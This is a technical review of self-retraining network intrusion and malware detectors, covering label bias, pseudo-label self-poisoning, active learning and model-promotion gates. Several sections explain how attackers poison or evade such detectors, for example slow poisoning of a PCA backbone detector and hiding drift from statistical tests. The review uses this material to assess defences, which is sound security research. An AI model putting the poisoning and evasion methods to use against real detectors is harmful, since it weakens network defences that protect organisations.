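To choose when to retrain, their method fits a linear regression to the results of earlier models and uses it to forecast the error rates of the current model and its possible replacements. Since there may be only ten or twenty earlier results, it treats each forecast as a range of possible values. It then estimates the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. To compare how badly each choice could turn out, it takes the 95th percentile of each cost, and retrains if the figure for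 retraining is lower.

On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, ADWIN retrained about once per trial regardless of the retraining cost, which it cannot take into account. When that cost was high (α = 0.9), the forecasting method retrained 0.1 times on average and had a total cost of 2.69, compared with 3.27 for the better of two ADWIN settings. When it was low (α = 0.1), the forecasting method retrained 2.5 times and had a total cost of 2.24, compared with 2.39 for ADWIN. A schedule computed with perfect knowledge of the future would have had a total cost of 2.68 at α = 0.9 and 1.93 at α = 0.1.

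Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the method performed best on six of seven datasets, though some of the margins were tiny. The exception was flight delays, where the 2023 staleness method did slightly better (2.275 against 2.287). None of the datasets came from network security. The method also needs labels to measure error rates in each period, so a pipeline that can't count missed attacks can't estimate their cost.

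### Labels that come only from alerts

Analysts mostly label events that the detector flagged, since those are the ones they see. They therefore correct many false alerts but not missed attacks. If the pipeline treats every event without an attack label as normal, each missed attack becomes a training example of normal behaviour.

Suppose the detector on the example network retrains every night, and each retraining doubles the number of missed attacks because the new model learns to ignore events like them. Suppose also that the analysts read every alert, and that their corrections reduce false alerts by a tenth with each retraining.

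| Detector | Attacks missed per day | False alerts per day | Precision | Actual recall | Recall according to analysts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10,000 | 0.98% | 99% | 100% |
| After round 1 | 2 | 9,000 | 1.08% | 98% | 100% |
| After round 2 | 4 | 8,100 | 1.17% | 96% | 100% |
| After round 3 | 8 | 7,290 | 1.25% | 92% | 100% |

Precision improves every night, and recall appears perfect because the analysts know only about attacks that the detector flagged. A trigger that waits for measured performance to fall would never fire, even though missed attacks have risen from one a day to eight.

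The doubling is an assumption. One wrong label among 10 million events may have no effect on the next model. The risk is greatest when the missed attacks resemble each other, for example when an intruder uses the same technique every day. The training data may then contain no correctly labelled examples of that technique to outweigh the wrong ones. An unsupervised detector can have the same problem, because it still learns to treat missed attacks as normal traffic.

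Unread alerts can do far more harm. Analysts who only have time to read 1,000 of the 10,099 daily alerts, chosen at random, will find about ten attacks. If the pipeline counts the unread alerts as normal, about 90 of the day's 100 attacks enter the training data with the wrong label. Leaving unread alerts out of training avoids this.

Missed attacks are harder to remove. If eight are hidden among roughly 10 million unflagged events, analysts checking at random would have to read about 1.25 million events to find one. At five minutes each, that would take more than 100,000 hours. Incident investigations and staged attacks can supply some of the missing labels, but staged attacks only measure recall for the techniques the testers thought of.

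### Detectors that train on their own predictions

A pipeline can retrain without analysts by using pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a model. *DroidEvolver* introduced an Android malware detector that updates itself with pseudo-labels and no human involvement. The detector combines several simple models that learn continuously. When one of them appears to be out of date, the others vote on the label for a new app, and that model trains on the result.

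In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested DroidEvolver after removing sources of bias from the original evaluation. Its performance soon began to degrade because the model poisoned itself by training on its own wrong labels, with no attacker involved. A model that labels a new kind of malware as harmless will train on that label and become more confident in it, so it will mislabel the next such app too.

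An unrealistically high proportion of malware in the evaluation data can hide this problem. In DroidEvolver's original evaluation, 51% of the apps (34,722 of 68,016) were malicious. With so much malware, nearly all of a good detector's malware labels would be correct. By contrast, if the pipeline on the example network used its alerts as examples of attacks, 99% of those examples would be harmless events.

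Kan and colleagues proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++, and still considered pseudo-labelling promising if designers update models very carefully. Later tests of DroidEvolver++ were discouraging. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared it with a new method on five malware datasets. The models first learned from labelled data, then updated themselves without new labels, in most cases every month. The table shows F1 scores as percentages; all columns except DroidEvolver++ use XGBoost.

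| Dataset | No updating | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retraining with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

DroidEvolver++ scored lower on every dataset than an XGBoost model that was never updated. Part of the gap may come from its simpler models, but on EMBER it also flagged 25% of harmless files, compared with 3.6% for the XGBoost model.

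ADAPT limits the damage by keeping the original labelled data in every training set and only adding pseudo-labels in which the model is confident. It has separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, and adjusts each of them at every update:

new threshold = λ × μ + (1 − λ) × old threshold.

Here μ is the model's average confidence in the new files it assigns to that class, and λ controls how quickly the threshold moves. For XGBoost on APIGraph, tuning gave a starting threshold of 0.97 for harmless apps and 0.70 for malware. The high threshold for harmless apps makes disguised malware less likely to enter the training data labeled as harmless. The lower threshold for malware lets the model learn from new variants that it classifies with less confidence.

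ADAPT also trains on altered copies of the data and on blended pairs of examples, which helps keep the model from becoming overconfident. Alam and colleagues do not claim that any of this protects against deliberate poisoning.

The low malware threshold increases false positives. On APIGraph, ADAPT with XGBoost reduced the share of malware missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. Wrong malware labels became more common over time, especially after four years. Malware made up 4% of the test apps in Drebin and 7% in APIGraph, so these errors would be a much bigger problem on the example network, where attacks are far rarer.

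Other recent systems learn from new data without human labels. *LFreeDA* (2025) adapts a Windows malware detector by training on old labelled files and new unlabelled files together, so the model has already adjusted to the new data when it produces pseudo-labels. It then discards the unreliable pseudo-labels, and it performed as well as methods given the true labels of 300 new files. *MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) avoids pseudo-labels during adaptation by training part of the model on a task that needs no labels, using a small sample of new files balanced between the classes. Such a sample would be hard to assemble on a network where almost nothing is an attack.

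### A few labels, well chosen

Instead of labelling whatever the detector flags, analysts can label the cases from which the model would learn most. This is called active learning. The simplest way to find them is to measure the model's uncertainty about a file x:

U(x) = 1 − max(f(x), 1 − f(x)),

where f(x) is the model's estimate of the probability that the file is malicious. U is highest, at 0.5, when the model can't decide. The weakness is that a model can be confidently wrong about a new kind of malware.

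Chen and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty by similarity as well. Their model represents each app as a point in space. Training pulls malicious apps from the same family close together, keeps other malicious apps loosely grouped, and pushes malicious and harmless apps apart. When a new app arrives, the software compares the model's provisional label with the labels of the app's nearest neighbours in the training data. If they conflict, the app gets a high uncertainty score and goes to an analyst. The software uses the provisional label only to choose which apps to send to analysts, and the model does not train on it.

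The method was tested on two sets of Android apps, one covering 2012 to 2018 (APIGraph) and one covering 2019 to 2021 (AndroZoo). Each month, the system chose a fixed number of apps for labelling, retrained, and classified the next month's apps. The table gives the average F1 as a percentage, with the best result from any earlier method for comparison.

| Labels per month | APIGraph: best earlier method | APIGraph: Chen and colleagues | AndroZoo: best earlier method | AndroZoo: Chen and colleagues |
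|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7 | 89.2 | 63.4 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| 200 | 88.5 | 92.7 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| 400 | 89.3 | 93.5 | 76.8 | 85.8 |

On the APIGraph dataset, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the new method missed 9%, with a false positive rate of 0.48%. With 50 labels a month, it reached about the same F1 as the best earlier method did with 400.

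However, the researchers took their labels from VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, rather than from an analyst. They assumed that these verdicts become correct over time, but a real analyst has to decide while the malware is still new, when labels are less reliable. *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* presents a tool for finding wrong labels on new malware. At a noise level of 41%, it found them with an F1 of 62%. It reduced the noise by about 26%, so most of the errors remained.

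Alam and colleagues also tested having an analyst label selected apps, with and without pseudo-labels for the rest. In this experiment, selecting the right 50 apps a month helped much more than adding pseudo-labels. On Drebin, XGBoost reached an F1 of 62.5% when the 50 apps were chosen at random and 81.3% when they were the ones the model was least certain about. Adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels raised this only to 81.7%. On APIGraph, the three scores were 79.2%, 88.7% and 89.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier table, in which XGBoost scored only 68.3% on Drebin despite retraining with all the true labels.

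This is good evidence for keeping people involved in labelling even if nobody approves the finished models. How many labels a network would need is less clear. The APIGraph test data contained about 4,000 apps a month, around 400 of them malicious, so 50 labels covered just over 1% of the apps. The same share of the example network's events would be about 3 million a month, which would take 250,000 hours to label. Analysts could label groups of similar events instead, but the most uncertain groups would probably still contain mostly unusual but harmless events.

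### Keeping old attacks in the training data

Even with correct labels, a detector trained only on recent data may forget an attack that has not occurred for a while, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) addresses this problem in optical networks, where an attacker might tap or jam a fibre. Its detector updates after every batch of, for example, 100 measurements. If the detector's accuracy on a batch falls below a limit such as 90%, the software replaces some of the harmless measurements with stored examples of past attacks until attacks make up half of the batch.

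The paper's abstract reports that this shortened the time the detector took to adapt by 37%, although the introduction attributes that figure to the method combined with a deeper neural network. The method assumes that operators go back and label attacks the detector missed. It also needs attacks to be common enough to affect accuracy. On the example network, a batch of 100 events would almost never contain an attack, so missed attacks would not lower accuracy to anywhere near 90%.

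An update can also lose individual detections while the overall score stays the same or improves. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* adds a training penalty when the new model misclassifies a sample that the old one classified correctly. On three datasets, this roughly halved these losses while overall detection stayed strong. The penalty requires knowing which of the old model's classifications were correct, so it can't protect detection of an attack that nobody has labelled.

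## How attackers can shape what the detector learns

An attacker can also put wrong examples into the training data on purpose, because a pipeline that retrains on live traffic accepts training data from anyone who can send traffic to the network. On the example network, an intruder with one stolen password can't edit the stored events, but every login and file access under that account adds new ones. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) compare this to having permission to append to a file but not overwrite it.

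Poisoning means adding training data so that the model learns something false. The attacker may want the detector to accept a particular attack later, or to raise so many false alarms that its owners switch it off. Evasion means changing the attack, rather than the model, until the current detector scores it as normal. In a pipeline that retrains without human review, evasion can become poisoning, because missed attacks can enter the training data as normal events.

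To poison a detector, an attacker needs some idea of what it classifies as normal and enough control over the incoming data to change that classification. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current model exactly. This is pessimistic but reasonable, since someone who can watch the same traffic can train a fairly good copy of the detector. The attacker's success depends heavily on how much of the data they control.

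### Moving a running mean

Kloft and Laskov analysed one of the simplest anomaly detectors. It treats each event as a point, keeps the mean of past events as its centre c, and flags any event that lies further than a radius r from c. An event x inside the radius raises no alert, and the detector uses it to update the centre:

new c = c + (x − c) / m,

where m is the number of events that the mean represents. Since x is at most r away from c, one accepted event can move the centre by at most r/m. The attacker wants to move it far enough for a planned attack, which is now outside the radius, to fall inside.

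If the detector keeps all its past events, m grows with each new one. Starting from n events, k accepted events can move the centre by at most

r × (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+k)) ≤ r × ln(1 + k/n).

Moving the centre by D radii therefore takes at least n × (e^D − 1) events. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov proved it differently. With a fixed learning weight of 1/n, each event can move the centre by r/n regardless of how many came before, so D × n events are enough. The table shows both results for n = 1,000.

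| Distance to move the centre | Events needed if the detector keeps all past events | Events needed with a fixed weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A detector that adapts faster therefore takes fewer events to poison. With a weight of 1/100, moving the centre by two radii would take only 200 events. But slower adaptation also makes it harder to follow legitimate changes. If the company's normal traffic gradually shifted by two radii, a detector that kept all its past events would need at least 6,389 harmless events to follow it, and the number grows with the length of its history. A detector with years of events would be very hard to poison, but it would follow changes in the network almost as poorly as a frozen one.

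The first row of the table matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of attack on web software. All of these attacks lay within 0.18 radii of the detector's boundary, where keeping all past events offers hardly any extra protection. When the attacker controlled all the new data, they had to replace at most 35% of the detector's 250 training requests for the poisoning to succeed. That detector discarded the stored request most similar to each new one. This rule slowed the attack to about half the speed of the fixed-weight case, but the centre still moved in proportion to the number of requests the attacker sent.

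### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

On a real network, other people's events pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν (nu) of the training data, and the mean of the ordinary events stays at the original centre. When the centre has moved by D radii, the attacker's events push it outwards by up to r/n each, while ordinary events pull it back by D × r/n on average. The two effects balance when

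ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by no more than 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by two radii would require two thirds of the data. For the 20 classes of web attack, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data. They simulated one of the hardest cases, which had a calculated limit of 15.2%. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

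Separate profiles make a detector more sensitive to unusual behaviour but also easier to poison, because the attacker needs only a large enough share of the data behind one profile. Across the whole example network, 5.5% of the traffic is a reassuringly large 550,000 or so events a day. For a rarely used server that has its own profile and sees 1,000 events a day, it is only 55. In a detector like NIDES, which has a profile for each user, someone who takes over a dormant account may supply all the new data for that profile.

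The limit also depends on whether the detector keeps accepting ordinary events. Once the centre has moved, some ordinary events on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector flags them and no longer learns from them, so they stop pulling the centre back. An attacker who gets this far can move the centre much faster, though the extra false alarms may reveal the attack.

### Slow poisoning of a backbone detector

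In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a more complex detector, which looks for floods of traffic crossing an internet provider's backbone. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. On Abilene, an American research network, four such directions captured most of the variation in traffic. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much variation falls outside them. In these experiments, the detector retrained every week.

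The attacker wanted to flood one route later without setting off the alarm. By adding extra traffic to that route during training, the attacker made large swings there look normal. In the strongest version, the attacker could see and add to the traffic on every link and knew future traffic levels. Rubinstein and colleagues call such knowledge unrealistic. With 10% more traffic on average, this attacker raised the share of missed floods from about 4% to 38%. Raising it to 90% took about 30% more traffic, which the network's operators would probably notice. An attacker who could see only one link also did fairly well.

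A slower attack was harder to spot. The attacker added a little extra traffic in the first week and slightly more each week after that. The pipeline removed the traffic the detector flagged before retraining, but treated the rest as normal in the next week's training data. After several weeks, the detector missed as large a share of floods as it did under the faster attacks, even though the attacker had added far less traffic. Removing flagged events before training therefore slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

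The evidence for the slow attack comes from simulated traffic whose general pattern stayed the same from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the PCA detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They argued that failure on stable traffic is strong evidence because stable traffic should be easier for a detector than changing traffic, where it can't tell harmless drift from poisoning. Their argument seems right, but the simulation can't show how much harm a slow attack would add to the errors the detector already made on real traffic.

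### Conflicting results from industrial control systems

Neural networks may be harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked autoencoders, which are neural networks that flag data they reconstruct poorly. These autoencoders monitored industrial equipment and retrained regularly on data that had raised no alert. The attacker controlled a sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain, but poisoning worked only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water treatment testbed, poisoning failed for all ten relevant attacks.

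Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that neural detectors for physical systems are more robust to poisoning than those for malware or images. But Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, later reported that poisoning was effective on both synthetic and real data, using the same two kinds of poisoning algorithm and an equally well-informed attacker. The most likely explanation is that success depends on the particular attack and the detector's settings. If so, ten failed attempts on one dataset are weak grounds for trusting neural networks in general.

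Poisoning may also be easier on an office network than in a water plant. In both studies, the false sensor readings went to the plant's controller as well as the detector, so the attacker couldn't poison the detector without affecting the plant. An intruder on the example network, however, can usually send strange but harmless traffic.

### Evading a detector that keeps learning

These poisoning experiments are more than five years old, and none of them involved a pipeline that chooses its own models. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (September 2026), Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues tested evasion against models from an online AutoML intrusion detector, which updates its models after each record. They used the smart-home dataset IoTID20 and assumed that the attacker could query a model and see its predictions, but not look inside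 it or tamper with its training data.

As a defence, they tested adversarial training, in which the model also learns from altered but correctly labelled copies of the training records. The most accurate model they reported, an ensemble called Leveraging Bagging, fell from 99.6% to 83.4% accuracy under attack without this training. With it, accuracy was 99.3% on unaltered records and 98.5% under attack. A second ensemble also reached 98.5% under attack, while the three other adversarially trained models fell to between 93.3% and 96.3%.

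These results probably overstate how much protection the defence gives. The simulated attacker looked only for single changes that would cause a mistake, not combinations of changes. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy stopped falling at larger attack budgets because of this narrow search, and that this doesn't show resistance to stronger attacks. They also tested the models on records used to train them. On the other hand, they didn't check whether the altered records could occur in real traffic or whether the attacks would still work, so some of the evasions may have been impossible in practice.

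Adversarial training can make a detector less accurate even when nobody attacks. For Leveraging Bagging, errors on unaltered records rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. A similar rise on the example network would add about 30,000 false alarms a day if all the extra errors were false alarms. The adversarially trained ensembles were also less accurate and less steady while learning from the stream.

The attack test used frozen models, so it measured only the immediate effect of evasion. In a live pipeline, the altered records could affect later training and even which model the pipeline selects. Nwokoye and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it, and they say the security of online AutoML hasn't been studied enough.

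### Hiding from the drift alarm

Slow poisoning changes the incoming data, so a drift test might reveal it. However, *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that many common tests miss some kinds of drift. For example, a pipeline that runs the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature separately, as described in the previous section, can miss a change in how the features are related. Suppose half of all file transfers are large and happen by day, and the other half are small and happen at night. If the two groups swap times, size and time each have the same distribution as before, so D is zero for both. The test misses the change, even though the security team might want to know about large transfers at night.

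Other blind spots depend on which periods the test compares. If it compares two neighbouring windows of the same length, it misses any pattern that repeats once per window, because each window contains one full cycle. A test with a fixed reference window also misses such patterns if their average matches the reference. A reference that keeps growing is harder to fool because, in theory, the test then misses only changes that happen before testing begins, and only if the data afterwards stays constant at its earlier average.

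Hinder and colleagues confirmed this on artificial streams of 1,000 records. For a repeating pattern, they compared neighbouring 100-record windows throughout the stream and recorded the lowest p-value. In nine out of ten runs it was above about 0.27, far too high to raise an alarm. The growing reference window detected the same pattern almost every time. However, they warn that such hidden changes may be numerically unstable. They also generated the entire stream, whereas an attacker on a busy network controls only a small part of the traffic. The experiments therefore show that the blind spots exist, but not how easily an intruder could use them.

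Combining different tests helps because a change must then escape all of them to go undetected. As with testing many features at once, however, this leads to more false alarms or less sensitivity. It can also be useful for a test to miss some changes. In a water network, Hinder and colleagues found that comparing one-day windows set off alarms at weekends, while comparing one-week windows avoided alarms from the weekly cycle and mainly detected a leak. A security team could also use one-week windows to avoid weekend alarms, but the test would then miss malicious activity that repeats every week.

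Even a drift alarm that works may lead to the wrong response. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) criticises drift detection for treating all changes alike, although changes caused by attackers depend on the detector they are trying to beat. If the pipeline responds to every drift alarm by retraining on recent data, an attacker who sets off the alarm can influence both when the model retrains and what it learns. This is a good reason for the pipeline to hold some alarms for investigation before retraining.

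### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to use statistics that a minority of the data can't distort. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the usual measure of spread in PCA with the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |x − median of all x|.

For the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.1 and the scaled median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1.5. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40, but the MAD stays at 1.5. Using the MAD instead of the standard deviation in PCA, together with a more robust alarm threshold, made the detector far harder to poison and hardly changed its error rates when there was no attack. The computation is harder than in ordinary PCA, so the software has to search for an approximate solution.

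Robust statistics are also slow to reflect legitimate changes. If the company moves its file storage in the middle of a training week, a median over that week will mostly reflect the old arrangement. A median also does little to protect the profile of a dormant account if the attacker supplies more than half of the data.

The pipeline can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one source, such as a user account or a device. If these limits kept an attacker's total share below 5%, Kloft and Laskov's formula implies that the centre would move by less than 0.053 radii. Even the closest of their 20 attack classes was 0.058 radii outside the boundary. But an attacker who controls ten devices, each with a limit of 1%, could still supply 10% of the data. Strict limits also underrepresent legitimate sources that are very active. If a backup server produces 20% of the network's events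 but is limited to 1% of the training data, its normal behaviour will look rarer than it is and may cause more false alerts.

Delaying training gives people time to find poisoned data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, until the pipeline can reliably estimate the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds a preset limit, the pipeline stops updating and restores a safe version of the detector. This prevents an attacker from pushing the detector's centre so far that ordinary events no longer pull it back. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data could move the centre by at most about 0.058 radii on average, only slightly more than before.

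On the example network, measuring this would be fairly easy, because 99% of alerts are false, so the share of events flagged is close to the false positive rate. Choosing the limit is harder. With a limit of 0.5%, the pipeline would keep updating until there were 50,000 false alerts a day, five times the usual number. With a limit of 0.2%, moving the file storage would stop the updates just when the pipeline needed to retrain, because the move raises the rate to 0.3%. A person would then have to decide whether the change was harmless, and each day of waiting would add about 20,000 false alerts. A delay of a day or a week may achieve little against slow poisoning, since each batch looks much like the last. Comparison with an old fixed model is more likely to reveal the change.

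Finally, the security team can keep some labelled data where live traffic can't reach it and require every new model to perform well on it. This data might combine ordinary traffic that analysts have checked with attacks the team has staged. The test can catch poisoning that weakens the detector in general, but it may miss a targeted attack. In such an attack, as Kravchik and Shabtai describe it, the poisoner tries to hide one attack while leaving the detector's other behaviour unchanged. If the protected data contains nothing like the hidden attack, the poisoned model will pass.

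Protected data also goes out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite an industrial testbed where the data changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. A detector trained only on protected data would therefore become outdated, as a frozen detector does. Using protected data only for testing is more practical, but the team still has to record new traffic whenever the network changes substantially and check that no intruder was active during the recording.

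## How the pipeline decides that a new model replaces the old one

A drift alarm can start a retraining run, but promoting the resulting challenger requires a separate prediction of whether it will do better than the incumbent on future traffic.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues write the value of a promotion as

V = Σₖ wₖ × [B(h′, k) − B(h, k)], for k = 1 to H.

Here h is the incumbent, h′ is the challenger, and B(h, k) is the balanced accuracy of h on the k-th future window of traffic. H is the number of windows the calculation looks ahead, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Promotion is worthwhile if V is positive, but nobody can compute V at the time of the decision because the traffic doesn't exist yet. The promotion gate therefore uses a probe, a small labelled sample of recent traffic, and deploys the challenger if

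B(h′, P) ≥ B(h, P) + ε,

where P is the probe and ε is a margin that covers the cost of switching models. If a deployment costs $1,000 and a false alert costs $5, the new model has to prevent 200 false alerts before the switch pays off. The cost of training doesn't belong in the margin, since rejecting the challenger won't recover it.

A gate can get closer to V by waiting for later data. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency markets, runs the old and new models on the same later data and promotes the new model only if its average loss is lower by at least a small margin. Market outcomes become known without anyone labelling them, but an attack that neither model flags may stay unlabelled for months.

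### Rules for accepting a challenger

| Rule | When the challenger replaces the incumbent |
|---|---|
| Always deploy | After every retraining run |
| Point gate | It scores at least as well on the probe |
| Strict gate | It scores better on the probe; a tie keeps the incumbent |
| Disagreement gate | The two models classify at least 15% of recent unlabelled events differently |
| McNemar's test | It wins significantly more of the events that only one model classifies correctly |
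| Sequential gate | A lower confidence bound on its advantage rises above zero |

McNemar's test counts only the events that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the models were equally good, which model got each of these events right would be like a coin toss. Suppose the challenger alone is right on five events and the incumbent alone on none. The chance of this result would be 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so the challenger passes at the 5% level. With four events, the chance would be about 6%, and the incumbent stays.

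Analysts want to stop labelling once the answer is clear, but repeating an ordinary test after every few labels raises the risk of passing a challenger that is no better than the incumbent. A sequential gate avoids this by scoring the evidence as a series of bets. In a simplified version, it starts with one unit and bets half of its total on the challenger at each label. An event that only the challenger classifies correctly multiplies the total by 1.5, one that only the incumbent classifies correctly multiplies it by 0.5, and any other event leaves it unchanged. If the challenger is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α set to 10%, the gate can promote the challenger when the total reaches 10, for example after six wins and no losses (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4).

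The most elaborate gate in the study, VBC-SG, computes sequential bounds separately for attacks and harmless events. It promotes the challenger if the lower bound on the gain in balanced accuracy is above zero, and rejects it if the upper bound is below zero. Otherwise it defers the decision and collects more labels from later traffic, up to a limit. Meanwhile, the incumbent stays in service and the pipeline considers no other challenger. The guarantee applies only to traffic like the probe, so a challenger that really was better on the probe can still do worse in service if the traffic changes.

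### When updating did harm

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested these rules on three public datasets of network traffic: CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. In the main experiments, each stream had 100 windows of 128 connections, half of them attacks. To simulate drift, they gradually replaced the original traffic with traffic that contained a different attack, such as a port scan. The detector was a support vector classifier, which learns a boundary between normal and attack records. They ran each block of experiments with 30 random seeds, and in the main comparisons they tested every rule on identical streams.

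In the first configuration, always deploying the challenger on ToN-IoT lowered balanced accuracy by 1.64 points on average compared with never updating (95% interval: 0.64 to 2.72). A gate with a 32-label probe turned this loss into a gain of 0.79 points. Taken alone, this result seems to strongly support using gates.

However, the average loss varied between blocks of seeds. Two other blocks of 30 seeds gave average losses of 1.97 and 4.95 points. In the worse block, the median stream lost 2.4 points, but seven of the 30 lost more than ten because a newly deployed challenger occasionally collapsed.

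The experiment had also handicapped the challengers. They had to use the incumbent's preprocessing, so the software scaled and compressed new traffic using the old traffic's statistics. They also trained on 512 examples per class, compared with the incumbent's 2,000. Follow-up experiments removed these handicaps one at a time. The table shows the effect of always deploying, in balanced-accuracy points relative to never updating. Each pair of rows with the same kind of stream uses the same block of seeds.

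| Stream | Challenger | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Incumbent's preprocessing, 512 examples per class | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Drift | Own preprocessing, 512 | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| No drift | Own preprocessing, 512 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| No drift | Own preprocessing, 2,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Drift, duplicates kept apart | Own preprocessing, 512 | +6.57 | +2.23 | +0.68 |
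| Drift, duplicates kept apart | Own preprocessing, 2,000 | +7.10 | +3.90 | +1.06 |

Once challengers had their own preprocessing, updating under drift helped on average in all three datasets. When there was no drift, the pipeline still caused a smaller loss by replacing a model that still worked well with one trained on a quarter as much data. This loss also disappeared on average when both models had the same amount of training data.

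The last two rows come from a check for duplicate records. Between 11% and 36% of the records repeated an earlier one exactly, and the original split let copies appear in both training and evaluation data. Keeping all copies of a record on the same side of the split reduced the benefit of the larger training set on ToN-IoT from 1.00 to 0.38 points. The benefit on all three datasets came mainly from fewer false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, for example, the false positive rate dropped from 31.2% to 27.5%, while recall fell from 97.9% to 97.5%.

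### When the gate helps

The gates helped when the challenger had less training data than the incumbent. On CICIDS2017 without drift, always deploying a 512-example challenger reduced performance by 1.70 points, while the strict gate limited the loss to 0.03. The strict gate rejected nearly all challengers, deploying about one new model per four streams instead of 3.7 per stream. With 2,000 examples per class, neither the point gate nor the strict gate gave a statistically significant benefit on average, and under drift the strict gate reduced performance by 0.34 points on UNSW-NB15.

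A 32-label probe therefore prevented bad replacements about as well as 2,976 more training labels per challenger (1,488 for each class). The probe is far cheaper if the labels cost the same, but it doesn't produce a better replacement.

Gates that estimate accuracy without fresh labels gave mixed results. ATC and DoC both use the model's confidence, and both need 512 labelled examples each time a model trains. ATC performed about as well as the point gate in five of six scenarios, but DoC scored 2.59 points lower than always deploying on CICIDS2017 under drift. No rule was always best, and the ranking changed with the amount of training data the challengers received.

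Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed real traffic 13 times in the order it was recorded. Deploying every retrained model never did worse than keeping the model frozen. The table shows the gains over the frozen model, in balanced-accuracy points, for the seven replays in their final set.

| Replay | Frozen model's balanced accuracy | Always deploy | Point gate | Strict gate | VBC-SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
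| CICIDS2017, Tuesday to Wednesday–Friday | 59.0% | +14.78 | +11.52 | +11.50 | +0.16 |
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.29 | +27.64 | +28.81 | +0.91 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday to Friday | 49.0% | +36.07 | +27.71 | +26.51 | +1.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.47 | +6.02 | +5.77 | +0.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Thursday | 48.3% | +0.88 | +0.88 | +0.42 | 0.00 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 20% for training | 82.9% | +8.35 | +9.90 | +11.13 | +10.76 |
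| UNSW-NB15, first 40% for training | 84.2% | +7.64 | +8.38 | +8.98 | +6.92 |

Cautious promotion gates are much less useful when the current model has already failed. In most of the CICIDS2017 replays, the frozen model was tested on a type of attack that was new to it and did little better than chance, so almost any retrained model was an improvement. VBC-SG deployed at most one new model per stream there and missed nearly all of the gain. On UNSW-NB15, the frozen model still worked fairly well and the strict gate did best, though the paper presents this as a description rather than a proven advantage. Under the first configuration, 39% of always-deploy promotions were harmful, compared with none of the 506 promotions by the most cautious gates.

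The incumbent's condition was also the best predictor of whether an update would help. Across 250 retraining triggers, the more balanced accuracy the incumbent had lost in the five windows before a trigger, the more the challenger gained in the five windows after it (with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70 in absolute value). The strength of the drift alarm was almost uncorrelated with the challenger's gain (−0.01 to 0.05). However, measuring the incumbent's decline requires labels.

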